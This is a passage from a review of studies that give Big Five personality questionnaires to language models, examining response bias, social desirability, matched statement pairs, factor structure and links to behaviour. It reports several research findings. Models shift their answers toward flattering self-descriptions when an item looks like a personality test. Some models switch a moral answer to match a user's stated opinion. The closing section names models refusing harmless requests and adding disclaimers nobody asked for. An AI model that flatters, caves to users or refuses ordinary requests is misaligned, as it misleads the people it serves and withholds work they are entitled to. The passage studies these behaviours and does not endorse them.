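
T = θ + (1 − 2p)b

The model in the earlier example, with a trait level of 3.2 and a bias of 0.8, would score 4.0 on a scale with no reverse-keyed items but 3.28 on a scale where 45% of the items are reverse-keyed.

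The same formula gives the share of the differences between models' final scores that comes from bias. If the bias share in the raw answers is 84%, as it was for neuroticism, the results are:

| Reverse-keyed share | Example of a scale with this keying | Share of score differences due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any scale with only forward items | 84% |
| 20% | Openness in the BFI-44 | 65% |
| 45% | Neuroticism in the IPIP-NEO-300 | 5% |

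The claim in Meyer and colleagues' title that the profiles are "largely a measurement artifact" therefore applies best to questionnaires with few reverse-keyed items. On the IPIP-NEO-300, most of the bias cancels out, leaving trait levels that cluster near the midpoint and differ little across the 56 models.

Researchers can produce almost any profile by choosing which items to score. Meyer and colleagues scored each model twice on the 14 scales and tasks that allowed it, once using only forward items and once using only reverse items. The two profiles differed for every model, including versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. The average bias was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, and it was larger on the risk measures (0.51) than on the personality measures (0.30).

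#### The average profile

The average profile can be informative even when the bias share is large. Suppose every model has a trait level near 4.2 for agreeableness, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and biases average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The bias share is 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 90%, yet all the models are agreeable and score that way on both forward and reverse items. Developers who train their models towards the same helpful character would produce this pattern, because the training would reduce differences in the trait and leave bias as the main difference between models.

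Studies of large models find average scores that response bias alone can't explain. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 scored 4.27 for agreeableness, 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism on the Big Five Inventory, compared with human averages of 3.66, 3.55 and 3.04. In the 44-item version, agreeableness and conscientiousness each have nine items, four of them reverse-keyed, so always answering 5 gives a score of only 3.2 on either trait. Always answering 1 gives 2.5 for neuroticism. To score as GPT-5 did, a model has to accept most of the flattering statements and reject most of the unflattering ones. The same is true of the conscientiousness score of 5.0 that La Cava and Tagarelli reported for Llama 3 8B.

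In Meyer and colleagues' panel, by contrast, the models' trait levels were near the midpoint on all five traits. The choice of models may partly explain this, since half of the open models have at most about 7.5 billion parameters, and the five that repeated one number have a trait level of exactly 3 by definition. The prompts also differed, and some prompts are more likely than others to elicit socially desirable answers. Meyer and colleagues have published their cleaned data, so anyone could calculate the average trait levels for the largest models and the proprietary models separately.

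#### Limits of the study

Meyer and colleagues used temperature 0, so they recorded only each model's most likely answer. This can hide a trait. Suppose a model answers forward items with 5 at probability .4, 4 at .5 and 3 at .1, and reverse items with 4 at .5, 3 at .1 and 2 at .4. Its most likely answer is always 4, which gives a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1. Its expected answers are 4.3 on forward items and 3.1 on reverse items, which give a trait level of 3.6 and a bias of 0.7. Meyer and colleagues consider it implausible that sampling would change their results much, given the size of the effects. Their checks with token scores support this for consistency, but they calculated the bias shares from single answers.

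They also acknowledge that ten proprietary models are too few for separate conclusions and that their response model leaves out other habits, such as preferring extreme answers or the midpoint. Many of the 56 models are related. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B count as two respondents, although they share a developer and much of their training. The confidence intervals treat all 56 as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

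Models still differ in ways that response bias can't explain. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) measured these differences without a questionnaire by having ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as arousal, morality and association with gender. It divided the variation in the ratings into what all the models shared, each model's general tendency to give high or low numbers, each model's distinctive ratings of particular words, and noise. The distinctive ratings accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for gender association. A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from other models' deviations. However, a model's ratings of individual words are very different from a trait such as agreeableness.

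### What the bias might be

In Meyer and colleagues' data, some models tended to agree and others to disagree, so "acquiescence" doesn't describe the bias well. Each model's tendency was fairly stable, at least within one type of questionnaire. It could therefore help a classifier recognise a model from its answers, as in Shao and colleagues' study, even if the models' traits didn't differ.

Some of the leaning towards disagreement may be a reasonable response to items that don't apply. A chatbot neither goes to parties nor avoids them. If it rejects both statements, its F and R are both low and the formula gives it a negative bias, even though its answers follow the content of the items. Li and colleagues' prompt could easily encourage this, because it asked models to compare each statement with their nature as an AI language model. A researcher could test this explanation by estimating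 the bias separately for items that make sense for a chatbot, such as those about planning or politeness, and items that assume a body or a social life.

Other biases depend on labels or position. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US census bureau's American Community Survey. They put the answers in random order and measured how much more often each model picked the option labelled A than it would if labels made no difference. All the models favoured A, especially the smaller ones. Averaged over the different orders, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly over the options. The preference for A was about as strong in base models as in instruction-tuned ones, so assistant training is unlikely to be its source. Meyer and colleagues tested no base models,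 and whether the same holds for rating scales is an open question.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models, four of them open, about legal texts in several ways, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, the models answered "no" to both kinds of question more often than he expected, and he concluded that models lean towards "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

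Braun's counts don't support this conclusion. A respondent who goes by the content will say "yes" to one of the two questions and "no" to the other, so half of the answers should be "yes". In his English data, four of the five models said "yes" more often than that: Llama 3.3 70B (65%), Gemma 2 27B (64%), Llama 3.1 8B (63%) and Mistral Small (60%). GPT-4o said "yes" 49% of the time. Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often a model had chosen the second option in a neutral version of the question. But "no" is the first option in the "disagree" question, and every model said "no" to that question less often than it had chosen the first option in the neutral version. In German and Polish he found no clear pattern.

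### Answers that look good

Balanced keying does not correct for social desirability. A respondent who wants to look kind will agree with "Respect others" and reject "Cut others to pieces". If they answer 5 and 1, the formulas give a trait level of 5 and a bias of 0, the same as for someone who really is kind. In Meyer and colleagues' analysis, social desirability therefore counts as part of the trait.

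Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, looked for it by changing how obvious the test was. They gave 100 Big Five items to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, in batches of different sizes, with a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4's average scores moved towards the desirable end of every trait as the batches grew:

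| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty items at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

The average change was 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Between batches of one and ten, Llama 3 70B's scores changed by 0.98 standard deviations and Llama 2 70B's by only 0.18. New wordings, random orders and different temperatures made little difference.

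Salecha and colleagues argue that models answer differently when the text looks like a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify five random items as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Alternatively, one flattering answer could lead to the next, since larger batches also let a model see its earlier answers. But when the prompt said that a single item came from a Big Five survey, GPT-4's scores rose about as much as with batches of five, which earlier answers can't explain.

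To separate this effect from acquiescence, the researchers reworded every item to mean the opposite. If GPT-4 were only agreeing more often in larger batches, its extraversion score would now fall as the batches grew. Instead, its scores still moved in the desirable direction, by an average of 0.38 points, compared with 0.81 for the standard version.

GPT-4's scores when it saw one item at a time may also help explain why studies disagree about the usual profile. Four of its five trait scores were within about a third of a point of the midpoint, much like those of Meyer and colleagues' models, which also saw items one at a time. La Cava and Tagarelli presented items this way too and got flattering profiles, but their prompt introduced the items as a personality assessment. Salecha and colleagues' results suggest that this introduction alone could raise the scores. These studies can't show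 which prompt comes closer to a model's real character, if it has one, because social desirability and a genuinely agreeable character predict the same answers.

### Choosing between equally good statements

In a forced-choice questionnaire, respondents choose which of several statements describes them better, so they can't claim every virtue at once. This works only if the statements are about equally flattering. Li and colleagues had each model rank groups of three statements whose desirability differed by up to two points on a ten-point scale. The models still scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, as they did on rating scales. But with differences of up to two points, a model could often still choose the more flattering statement.

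Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, matched the statements much more closely. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the desirability of 100 IPIP items 30 times on a nine-point scale. As a check, both also rated 100 adjectives, and their ratings correlated at .95 with published human ones. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs from the items. It kept the largest difference in desirability within a pair as small as possible, required the two statements to measure different traits, and used each trait 12 times. The largest difference was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03. These are three of the pairs:

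- "Respect others" (9.00) and "Remain calm under pressure" (9.00)
- "Am the life of the party" (6.47) and "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" (6.45)
- "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) and "Dislike myself" (1.02)

The model answers on a seven-point scale from "left statement describes me much more accurately" to the same for the right statement. The researchers can't simply count how often each trait wins, because every win for one trait is a loss for another and all respondents would end up with the same total. They used a statistical model instead. Each statement has an appeal of aθ, where θ is the respondent's level on the trait and a is how strongly the statement reflects it, with a negative sign if the statement is reverse-keyed. The answer depends on the difference in appeal:

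η = (a_R θ_R − a_L θ_L) / √2

The larger η is, the more likely the respondent is to favour the right-hand statement. The program estimates all the traits together from the 30 comparisons.

#### The test and its cost

Okada and colleagues tested nine proprietary models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played 50 invented people whose Big Five levels the researchers had set in advance. It answered both ordinary rating scales and the pairs, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to make a really good impression. The researchers measured faking as the average change in a trait score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change.

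Nine models and five traits gave 45 comparisons for each format. All 45 showed a significant shift in the desirable direction on the rating scales, but only four did on the matched pairs. Some models still shifted noticeably, so the method reduced faking but didn't eliminate it.

The pairs were often less accurate than the rating scales. Okada and colleagues measured accuracy by correlating the estimated trait scores with the levels they had assigned. Most models' correlations on the pairs were at least .50, which the researchers consider acceptable, but a correlation of .50 means that the assigned levels account for only a quarter of the variation in the estimates. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the pairs, because a model gave 60 answers on the rating scales and only 30 on the pairs. With equal numbers of answers, the difference in accuracy might be smaller.

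These results are not default profiles, because all the models were playing a person, and none of the models were open. The experiment shows that matched pairs make it harder for a model to look good when instructed to. It does not show whether they also remove the flattering answers a model gives without such an instruction, which is harder to test because no one knows the correct scores.

The pairs may also remove real differences between models. In all 30, the two statements are either both flattering or both unflattering. Suppose one model really is more agreeable, conscientious, extraverted, open and emotionally stable than another, by the same amount on each trait. If all the statements reflect their traits equally strongly, both sides of every pair change by the same amount, η stays the same, and the two models give the same answers. The design therefore can't distinguish a model that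 is higher on all five traits from one whose answers only describe it that way.

Research on people points to the same difficulty. In *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, Bäckström and Björklund (2023) ran simulations in which rating scales and forced-choice tests gave increasingly similar information, including social desirability, as long as there were many items and the choices mixed positively and negatively keyed statements. They recommend rewording the items so that neither answer looks better, which would work in either format. That is easier for extraversion, where both talkative and quiet people can be respectable, than for agreeableness, where most statements describe kindness or cruelty.

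## Whether the Big Five describes models and tells them apart

Balanced keying and matched pairs can improve a Big Five score, but neither tests whether the five traits apply to models. Psychologists derived those traits from people's ratings of people. For the traits to describe language models too, the items have to make sense for a model, the scores have to differ between models, and the answers have to fall into the same five groups. Zierahn and colleagues tested all three conditions in July 2026, using more than four times as many models as Meyer and colleagues had, and got mostly negative results.

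### Items written for people

A test has content validity if its items cover the trait and make sense for whoever takes the test. Psychologists usually judge this from expert ratings of the items, before looking at anyone's answers. Zierahn and colleagues compared the content validity of five candidate Big Five inventories. The items did not reach an adequate standard in their original human wording, but could when adapted for language models.

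The narrower traits within the IPIP-NEO may explain why. Cooperation and dutifulness apply quite well to a chatbot, which can follow or ignore instructions. Gregariousness and excitement-seeking describe someone with a social life, and nobody knows whether models feel anxiety. Extraversion and neuroticism therefore probably lose more of their meaning when applied to models than agreeableness and conscientiousness do. This would fit Shao and colleagues' finding that models most often skipped items about sociability and emotions.

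Content validity doesn't ensure that an item can tell models apart. Nearly every assistant would agree with "Follows instructions carefully," for example, even though it is a sensible item for a chatbot.

Zierahn and colleagues gave 244 models from 49 families the inventory that did best in this comparison. Because they chose it for its suitability, badly worded items are unlikely to be the main reason for the results.

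### Scores that hardly separate the models

Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in the scores:

σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_rest) = 0.03

If all the scores together have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 × √0.03, or about 0.09 points. About two-thirds of the models would then be within 0.09 points of the overall average. Zierahn and colleagues conclude that the Big Five doesn't capture meaningful differences between models.

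Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou found statistically significant differences on four of the five traits, and Shao and colleagues found them on 19 of 20 dimensions. These findings are compatible with the 3%, because with enough data even a very small difference becomes significant.

The usual test compares the variation between models' averages with the variation within models. If models account for 3% of the variance and each has n independent scores, the expected ratio is roughly

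F = 1 + n × 0.03 / 0.97

With 244 models and ten scores each, F is 1.31 and the threshold for significance is about 1.16. So ten scores per model would usually be enough to find a "significant difference between models" even though the models account for almost none of the variance.

Whether such a difference is useful depends on how many scores a researcher can average. The table shows how reliable a model's average would be, and how often averages would rank two randomly chosen models correctly, assuming normal distributions.

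| Independent scores per model | Reliability of the average | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .03 | 56% |
| 10 | .24 | 66% |
| 100 | .76 | 84% |
| 1,000 | .97 | 94% |

Comparing one score from each model ranks a pair correctly barely more often than chance. A thousand independent scores from each would rank most pairs correctly, but a thousand repeats of one prompt are not independent.

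The studies also calculate the models' share of variance from different totals. The total in Shao and colleagues' effect size includes only variance from models and repeated runs. For example, models might account for 3% of all variance, repeated runs for 0.5%, and other sources, such as changes of wording, for 96.5%. Leaving out the other sources raises the models' share to 0.03 / 0.035, or 86%, although the models are no further apart. Shares from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless their totals include the same sources of variation.

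Meyer and colleagues traced most of the variation between their models to response bias, so even a small difference between models may not be a difference in the trait.

### What it means for items to move together

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between items across a group of respondents. Suppose four people rate themselves from 1 to 5 on four adjectives:

| Person | Talkative | Sociable | Tidy | Punctual |
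|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Cara | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Dan | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

"Talkative" and "sociable" correlate at .80, and "tidy" and "punctual" at 1. Every correlation between the two pairs is zero, so knowing that someone is talkative doesn't help predict whether they are tidy. A factor analysis would find two factors, which a psychologist might call extraversion and conscientiousness. An item's loading measures how closely it follows a factor. When the factors are unrelated and everything is on a standard scale, the loading is the correlation between the item and the factor. Two items that load .8 and .7 on the same factor, and on nothing else, should correlate at .8 × .7 = .56.

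A trait score is only informative if its items correlate across models. In a group where talkative models are no more likely to be sociable, one model might answer 5 for talkativeness and 1 for sociability, and another might answer the reverse. Both would get an extraversion score of 3, which doesn't describe either of them.

The opposite problem arises if all four items rise and fall together. The group then has one factor, and the scores for extraversion and conscientiousness measure the same thing. Zierahn and colleagues found something close to this. Across their models, four of the Big Five traits collapsed into one, with correlations of at least .92. In people, the five traits correlate only weakly.

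When two traits correlate at .92 across models, the models' profiles on those traits can differ very little. If each trait has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across models, the gap between a model's two scores has a standard deviation of only 0.2 × √(2 × (1 − .92)), or 0.08 points. Researchers could still say that one model scores higher than another overall, but they could hardly call one model conscientious and another open.

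#### What the single dimension might be

One candidate is desirability. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) used language models to analyse how people use trait words in books and online posts, and found a general factor running from undesirable to desirable traits. A model trained on such text and then trained to be a good assistant might take on the desirable traits as a group. Models would then differ mainly in how strongly they had taken on those traits.

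Response bias is another possible explanation, and the two explanations predict different results for neuroticism. If most items are forward-keyed, a model that tends to agree will score higher on all five traits, including neuroticism. A model that gives flattering answers will score lower on neuroticism and higher on the other four. The sign of the correlations between neuroticism and the other traits would therefore help tell the explanations apart.

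*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) adds a third possibility. It gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models with a neutral prompt and looked for the single dimension that best summarised the differences between them. This dimension accounted for 47.1% of the between-model variance, compared with about 8% if the 45 scores had been unrelated. Models at one end were more willing to attribute felt experience to themselves and gave less socially desirable answers. Each tendency explained some variation that the other didn't.

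On many items about emotion, a model that denies having feelings will also deny being anxious or angry, which is also the flattering answer. Two models could therefore get different neuroticism scores because one describes itself as having an inner life and the other doesn't, and calling the first "more neurotic" would be misleading.

The 47.1% and 3% figures are also compatible, because 47.1% is a share of the differences between models and 3% is a share of all the variance.

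Other questionnaires have the same difficulty. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (Münker) reports that none of six models reproduced the four styles of humour that a humour questionnaire is designed to measure, although subsamples of people gave very consistent results. An inventory written for models can produce its own factors. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026), another version of the paper discussed earlier, identifies five: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity.

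### The case for valid scores

The best evidence for the Big Five comes from Serapio-García and colleagues. A peer-reviewed version of their 2023 paper, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families and collected 523,750 answers from each.

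Their standard was much stricter than that of most studies of models. A trait score had to reach .70 on three measures of reliability. The IPIP-NEO-300 score had to correlate at .60 or more with the score for the same trait on the BFI-44, and this correlation had to exceed those with the other traits by at least .40 on average. The scores also had to relate to measures of mood, aggression, values and creativity as they do in people.

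Large instruction-tuned models did well. These are some of the correlations, averaged over the five traits:

| Model | Same trait on both tests | Gap over other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (base) | .00 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .59 | .15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .82 | .39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | .80 | .40 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 |

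The personality scores also often correlated strongly with other measures. In Flan-PaLM 540B, a closed Google model, conscientiousness correlated at .74 with valuing achievement and .73 with valuing conformity. Response bias alone is unlikely to explain this whole pattern, because it would not make scores for the same trait agree so much better than scores for different traits.

Serapio-García and colleagues also compared the questionnaire scores with text the models wrote, not just with other questionnaires. They told four models to play characters with different levels of each trait, had them write social media posts, and used separate software to rate the personality in the posts. The ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

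### Where the respondents came from

These correlations are based on 1,250 "respondents" for each model, all of which are that same model playing a character. Serapio-García and colleagues created them by combining 50 short biographies, placed before the items, with five introductory phrases and five versions of the answer instructions (50 × 5 × 5).

One biography describes someone who has depression and anxiety and rarely goes out. A capable model will give this character high neuroticism and low extraversion on both tests, and will probably give a cheerful camper the reverse. This agreement between the tests shows that the model understood the biographies and answered consistently with them. Serapio-García and colleagues noted that validity improved along with reading comprehension and reasoning, and they suspect that the same mechanisms underlie both.

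A simple equation shows why this can't establish that models differ in the traits. Suppose the score of a model playing a character is

x = μ + a + b + e

where μ is the overall average, a is the model's own level, b is the effect of the character and e is noise. Within one model, a is the same for all 1,250 respondents, so it has no effect on any correlation between them. Two models could be identical without a persona, or two points apart, and their validity results would be the same.

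The writing task has the same limitation, since the character description shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the descriptions covered nine levels of each trait, from extremely low to extremely high, and a wider range of respondents usually produces higher correlations.

The 1,250 respondents come from 50 biographies, each used 25 times with small changes in wording, such as "Thinking about the statement" instead of "Reflecting on the statement". For a correlation of .80, the 95% confidence interval is .78 to .82 with 1,250 independent respondents but .67 to .88 with 50. Even .67 is a strong correlation, so the basic result holds. A more important gap is that all five answer formats ran in the same direction, from disagreement or inaccuracy at 1 to agreement or accuracy at 5. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language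 Models?* (2025) found that reliability dropped significantly when the order of the options changed, with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B particularly inconsistent.

On the averages, only five of the 18 models reach the required gap of .40. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct is the only open model among them, with a gap of exactly .40. Llama 2-Chat 70B falls short by .01, a difference too small to justify classifying the two models differently.

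Serapio-García and colleagues used factor analysis only as an exploratory check. They considered the repeated biographies unsuitable for it and argued that trait averages don't need it if the other checks succeed. For GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, over 72% of the IPIP items loaded on the factor expected from human responses. For Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, the only open model that met the .40 requirement, under 45% did.

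The results are still good evidence that large models can portray human traits, and other work supports them. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, models received the Big Five answers of 816 people and predicted how each would answer nine other questionnaires. The correlations between questionnaires in the predicted answers closely matched those in the people's own answers (R² above .88). *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* found five factors resembling the Big Five in the probabilities that models gave to trait adjectives, and these factors explained 74.3% of the variance. Models have evidently learned a great deal about how traits correlate in people.

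A model's ability to vary the Big Five traits separately when playing characters doesn't mean that models differ from one another along five separate traits. When Serapio-García and colleagues told one version of Flan-PaLM to change its other traits, its median openness score stayed near 3. But four of the five traits vary together across the models that Zierahn and colleagues compared.

The team that reported the more favourable results also warns against "blindly trusting survey instruments" designed for human characteristics, according to Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*.

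### Measurement invariance

Researchers can compare a model's score with a person's only if the questionnaire works the same way for both. This property, called measurement invariance, means that two respondents with the same level of a trait are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to.

Among humans, agreement with the item "I feel comfortable around people" rises with extraversion. If all chatbots agree with it because their developers trained them to be welcoming, the item doesn't measure how extraverted each one is, and its loading is zero. Alternatively, the item might follow extraversion equally closely in both groups, but chatbots might answer a point higher than equally extraverted people. Comparisons among chatbots could then still work, but comparisons with people would be wrong by a point on that item. Psychologists therefore test whether the loadings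 match, then whether the starting levels do, and finally whether the amount of unexplained variation does.

In an early test in 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave the 60-item BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B while each model played 100 different personas. They checked whether the items fell into the same five groups as in people's answers, and they did not for any of the models. GPT-4's answers separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items to some extent, but the other two models' answers hardly did.

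They then ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which measures how well groups of items specified in advance fit the data. On one common index, the CFI, 1 is a perfect fit and .95 is the usual minimum. When each item was given in a separate conversation, the five-trait model scored .53 for GPT-4, .29 for Llama 2 and .24 for GPT-3.5. The fit was too poor to make the staged comparison with people worthwhile.

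People's answers didn't reach .95 either, scoring .71 on a different questionnaire. Human answers to the BFI-2 fit acceptably or nearly so only when the analysis allows for three subgroups within each trait and a general tendency to agree. That version of the analysis produced no solution for any of the language models. A sample of 100 personas is also small for 60 items, which have 1,770 correlations between them. It is therefore clearer that the models differ from people than exactly how poorly the models' answers fit.

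Cronbach's alpha did not reveal the problem. It averaged .90 for GPT-4 and .85 for Llama 2, close to the human figure of .87. Sühr and colleagues argue that alpha can't be read as reliability here because it assumes that a scale's items all measure one factor, and these items did not.

Their results are less favourable than those of Serapio-García and colleagues, perhaps because the IPIP-NEO-300 has five times as many items or because the PaLM models were better at portraying people. But both teams relied on personas, so they mainly tested how well a model portrays differences between people. Sühr and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The models gave the same answer to most items every time, which left too little variation for a factor analysis.

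## Whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour

Factor analysis compares a model's answers only with each other. But someone choosing a model usually wants to know how it will behave, for example whether a model with a high agreeableness score is quicker to give in to a user who is wrong. Serapio-García and colleagues found that questionnaire scores matched the personality in posts by the same models, but they had given the models character descriptions, which shaped both the scores and the posts. Researchers who tested models without an assigned character have found much weaker links between scores and behaviour.

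### Card games, stereotypes and changes of mind

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve instruction-tuned models two questionnaires and a set of tasks adapted from experiments on people. Ten of the models are open, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Llama 3.1 405B, and the other two are GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questionnaires were the Big Five Inventory and a test of self-regulation, which means self-control and the pursuit of goals. The tasks gave five measures of behaviour:

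- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
- Stereotyping: the model pairs words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of two social groups.
- Calibration: the model answers factual questions, half of which mention invented things, and rates its confidence. The researchers compare its confidence with its accuracy.
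- Steadiness of confidence: the model reviews its answers and rates its confidence again.
- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposite opinion. The researchers record whether it switches.

Research on people suggests a direction for most links between traits and tasks. Self-regulated people take fewer risks, for example, and agreeable people conform more. Han and colleagues fitted a regression for each model and task, and counted how often the sign of a trait's coefficient matched the direction expected from people. If the traits had no connection to behaviour, the signs would match about half the time.

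The share of links that ran in the human direction ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness, and no trait was clearly different from 50%. By model, the share was 43–50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance, because six traits and five measures give at most 30 links per model, and 30 coin tosses come up between 32% and 68% heads about 95% of the time. These shares ignore the size of each link, but the larger links were no more human-like. About 24% of all the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the human direction.

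Even a valid test wouldn't match behaviour every time, because traits predict single acts weakly in people too. If the true correlation between a trait and a behaviour were .20, a sample of 27 observations would show the right sign about 84% of the time, or somewhat less with six traits in one regression. Most of the models fell well short of that rate.

The 27 observations all come from the same model, run three times with each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The regression for Llama 3 8B therefore tests whether it takes more risks under the settings that also raise its extraversion score, not whether it takes more risks than a model with a lower score. Like the correlations in Serapio-García and colleagues' study, these regressions can't detect the effects of a default trait, which stays the same across settings. The results are good evidence that small shifts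 in a model's self-report don't go with matching shifts in its behaviour, but weaker evidence about differences between models.

Han and colleagues also tried to produce a larger shift with persona prompts. A prompt describing an agreeable character raised agreeableness scores so much that one could almost tell from the score which prompt a model had received. In a logistic regression, a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of the agreeable prompt by at least 37. For sycophancy, the multiplier was only 0.95 to 1.4. A prompt describing a self-regulated character also changed questionnaire scores but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

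### The replies a model is likely to give

Card games and word-pairing tests are very different from what most people use chatbots for. Song and colleagues compared their eight open models' questionnaire profiles with the replies those models were likely to give to ordinary users. The replies came from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, with five possible replies to each. 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and took a short personality questionnaire. Their answers were used to tag the replies with the traits they express. For example, a reply got an agreeableness tag if its ratings correlated at .30 or more with people's agreeableness scores.

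Song and colleagues scored each trait using every query that had at least one reply tagged with that trait. They calculated the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce each tagged reply, averaged these values within each query, and then averaged the results across queries. Suppose one query has two agreeable replies, with log-probabilities of −40 and −50, and another has one, at −35. The first query averages −45, so the agreeableness score is (−45 − 35) / 2 = −40. Averaging within queries first prevents queries with more tagged replies from counting more.

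They then ranked each model's five traits by this score and compared that ranking with the BFI-44 ranking. The table also repeats the comparison between the two questionnaires.

| Model | BFI-44 with BFI-10 | BFI-44 with likely replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | .30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .70 | −.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .92 | .41 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .90 | .70 |
| Qwen3 30B | .89 | −.50 |
| Qwen3 235B | .21 | .90 |
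| gpt-oss-20b | .67 | .60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | .90 | .20 |
| Average | .77 | .26 |

The questionnaires agree with each other much better than with the replies, and the gap is statistically significant (p = .016). The BFI-10's average correlation with the replies is only .11.

The figures for individual models are very rough because each ranking has only five places. Swapping two neighbouring traits lowers a perfect correlation to .90. Correlations between random rankings have a standard deviation of .50, so an average of .26 over eight models isn't clearly above zero. Qwen3-235B has the best match here, as it did in Han and colleagues' study, but its correlation with the replies falls from .90 to .05 if the BFI-10 replaces the BFI-44.

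The scoring also has two weaknesses. First, a longer reply has a lower total probability, so a trait with long replies will rank lower. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average per token, and the gap between the two kinds of agreement remained. Second, the traits draw on different sets of queries. If the queries with replies tagged for openness are on subjects that are harder to predict, openness will score low in every model. Comparing each tagged reply with the other replies to the same query would remove this effect.

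Song and colleagues checked whether the replies and the questionnaires are related in people. They estimated the links between traits and replies in four-fifths of the raters and tested them on the rest. People identified more with the replies that suited their questionnaire profiles (p = .001), so it was reasonable to expect some agreement in models. But the raters only reported which replies resembled their thinking, and nobody observed what they would have written themselves, so the human result compares two kinds of self-report.

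#### Items that give away their trait

Song and colleagues think the questionnaires produce tidy profiles because models can identify what each item measures. The item "Has a forgiving nature" obviously concerns agreeableness. A reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend may also have an agreeableness tag, but its wording doesn't indicate the trait.

Seven of the models were asked whether each item or reply measured a given trait or value. Their answers were scored with F1, which combines the share of correct matches a model finds with the share of its chosen matches that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The models averaged .83 on the BFI-44 and .09 on the replies. Larger models did better on the questionnaires but no better on the replies.

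The models were also more consistent within each trait on the questionnaire than in their reply probabilities. On the BFI-44, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with about 9% if the items had been assigned to traits at random. In the reply probabilities, the trait a reply was tagged with explained no more of the variation than random tags would, so a model that favoured one agreeable reply was no more likely to favour another.

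To test their explanation, Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make the traits less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a statement about keeping a conversation going after everyone else has run out of things to say. The share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. Agreement between the questionnaires and the replies also improved.

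This is good evidence that obvious wording makes the answers more consistent. Obvious wording doesn't account for all of the consistency, since 24% is still well above chance, and the models could still recognise many of the rewritten items. Some of the rewriting may have changed the meaning. For example, someone who talks long after others have stopped sounds more tiresome than someone who is talkative. People can also see what "is talkative" measures, but their answers are still informative when they are based on how they usually behave. A model's answers may instead be based on what it has learned about the trait and about which answer looks good.

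### Statements written for chatbots

The Big Five may also be the wrong traits for chatbots. To test this, Contreras started from behaviour that AI researchers had already seen vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing with mistaken users and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He added 60 scenarios, each with four possible responses, to his 240 rating statements. He kept the five-point scale of the BFI-44 so that any difference in results couldn't come from a change in answer format.

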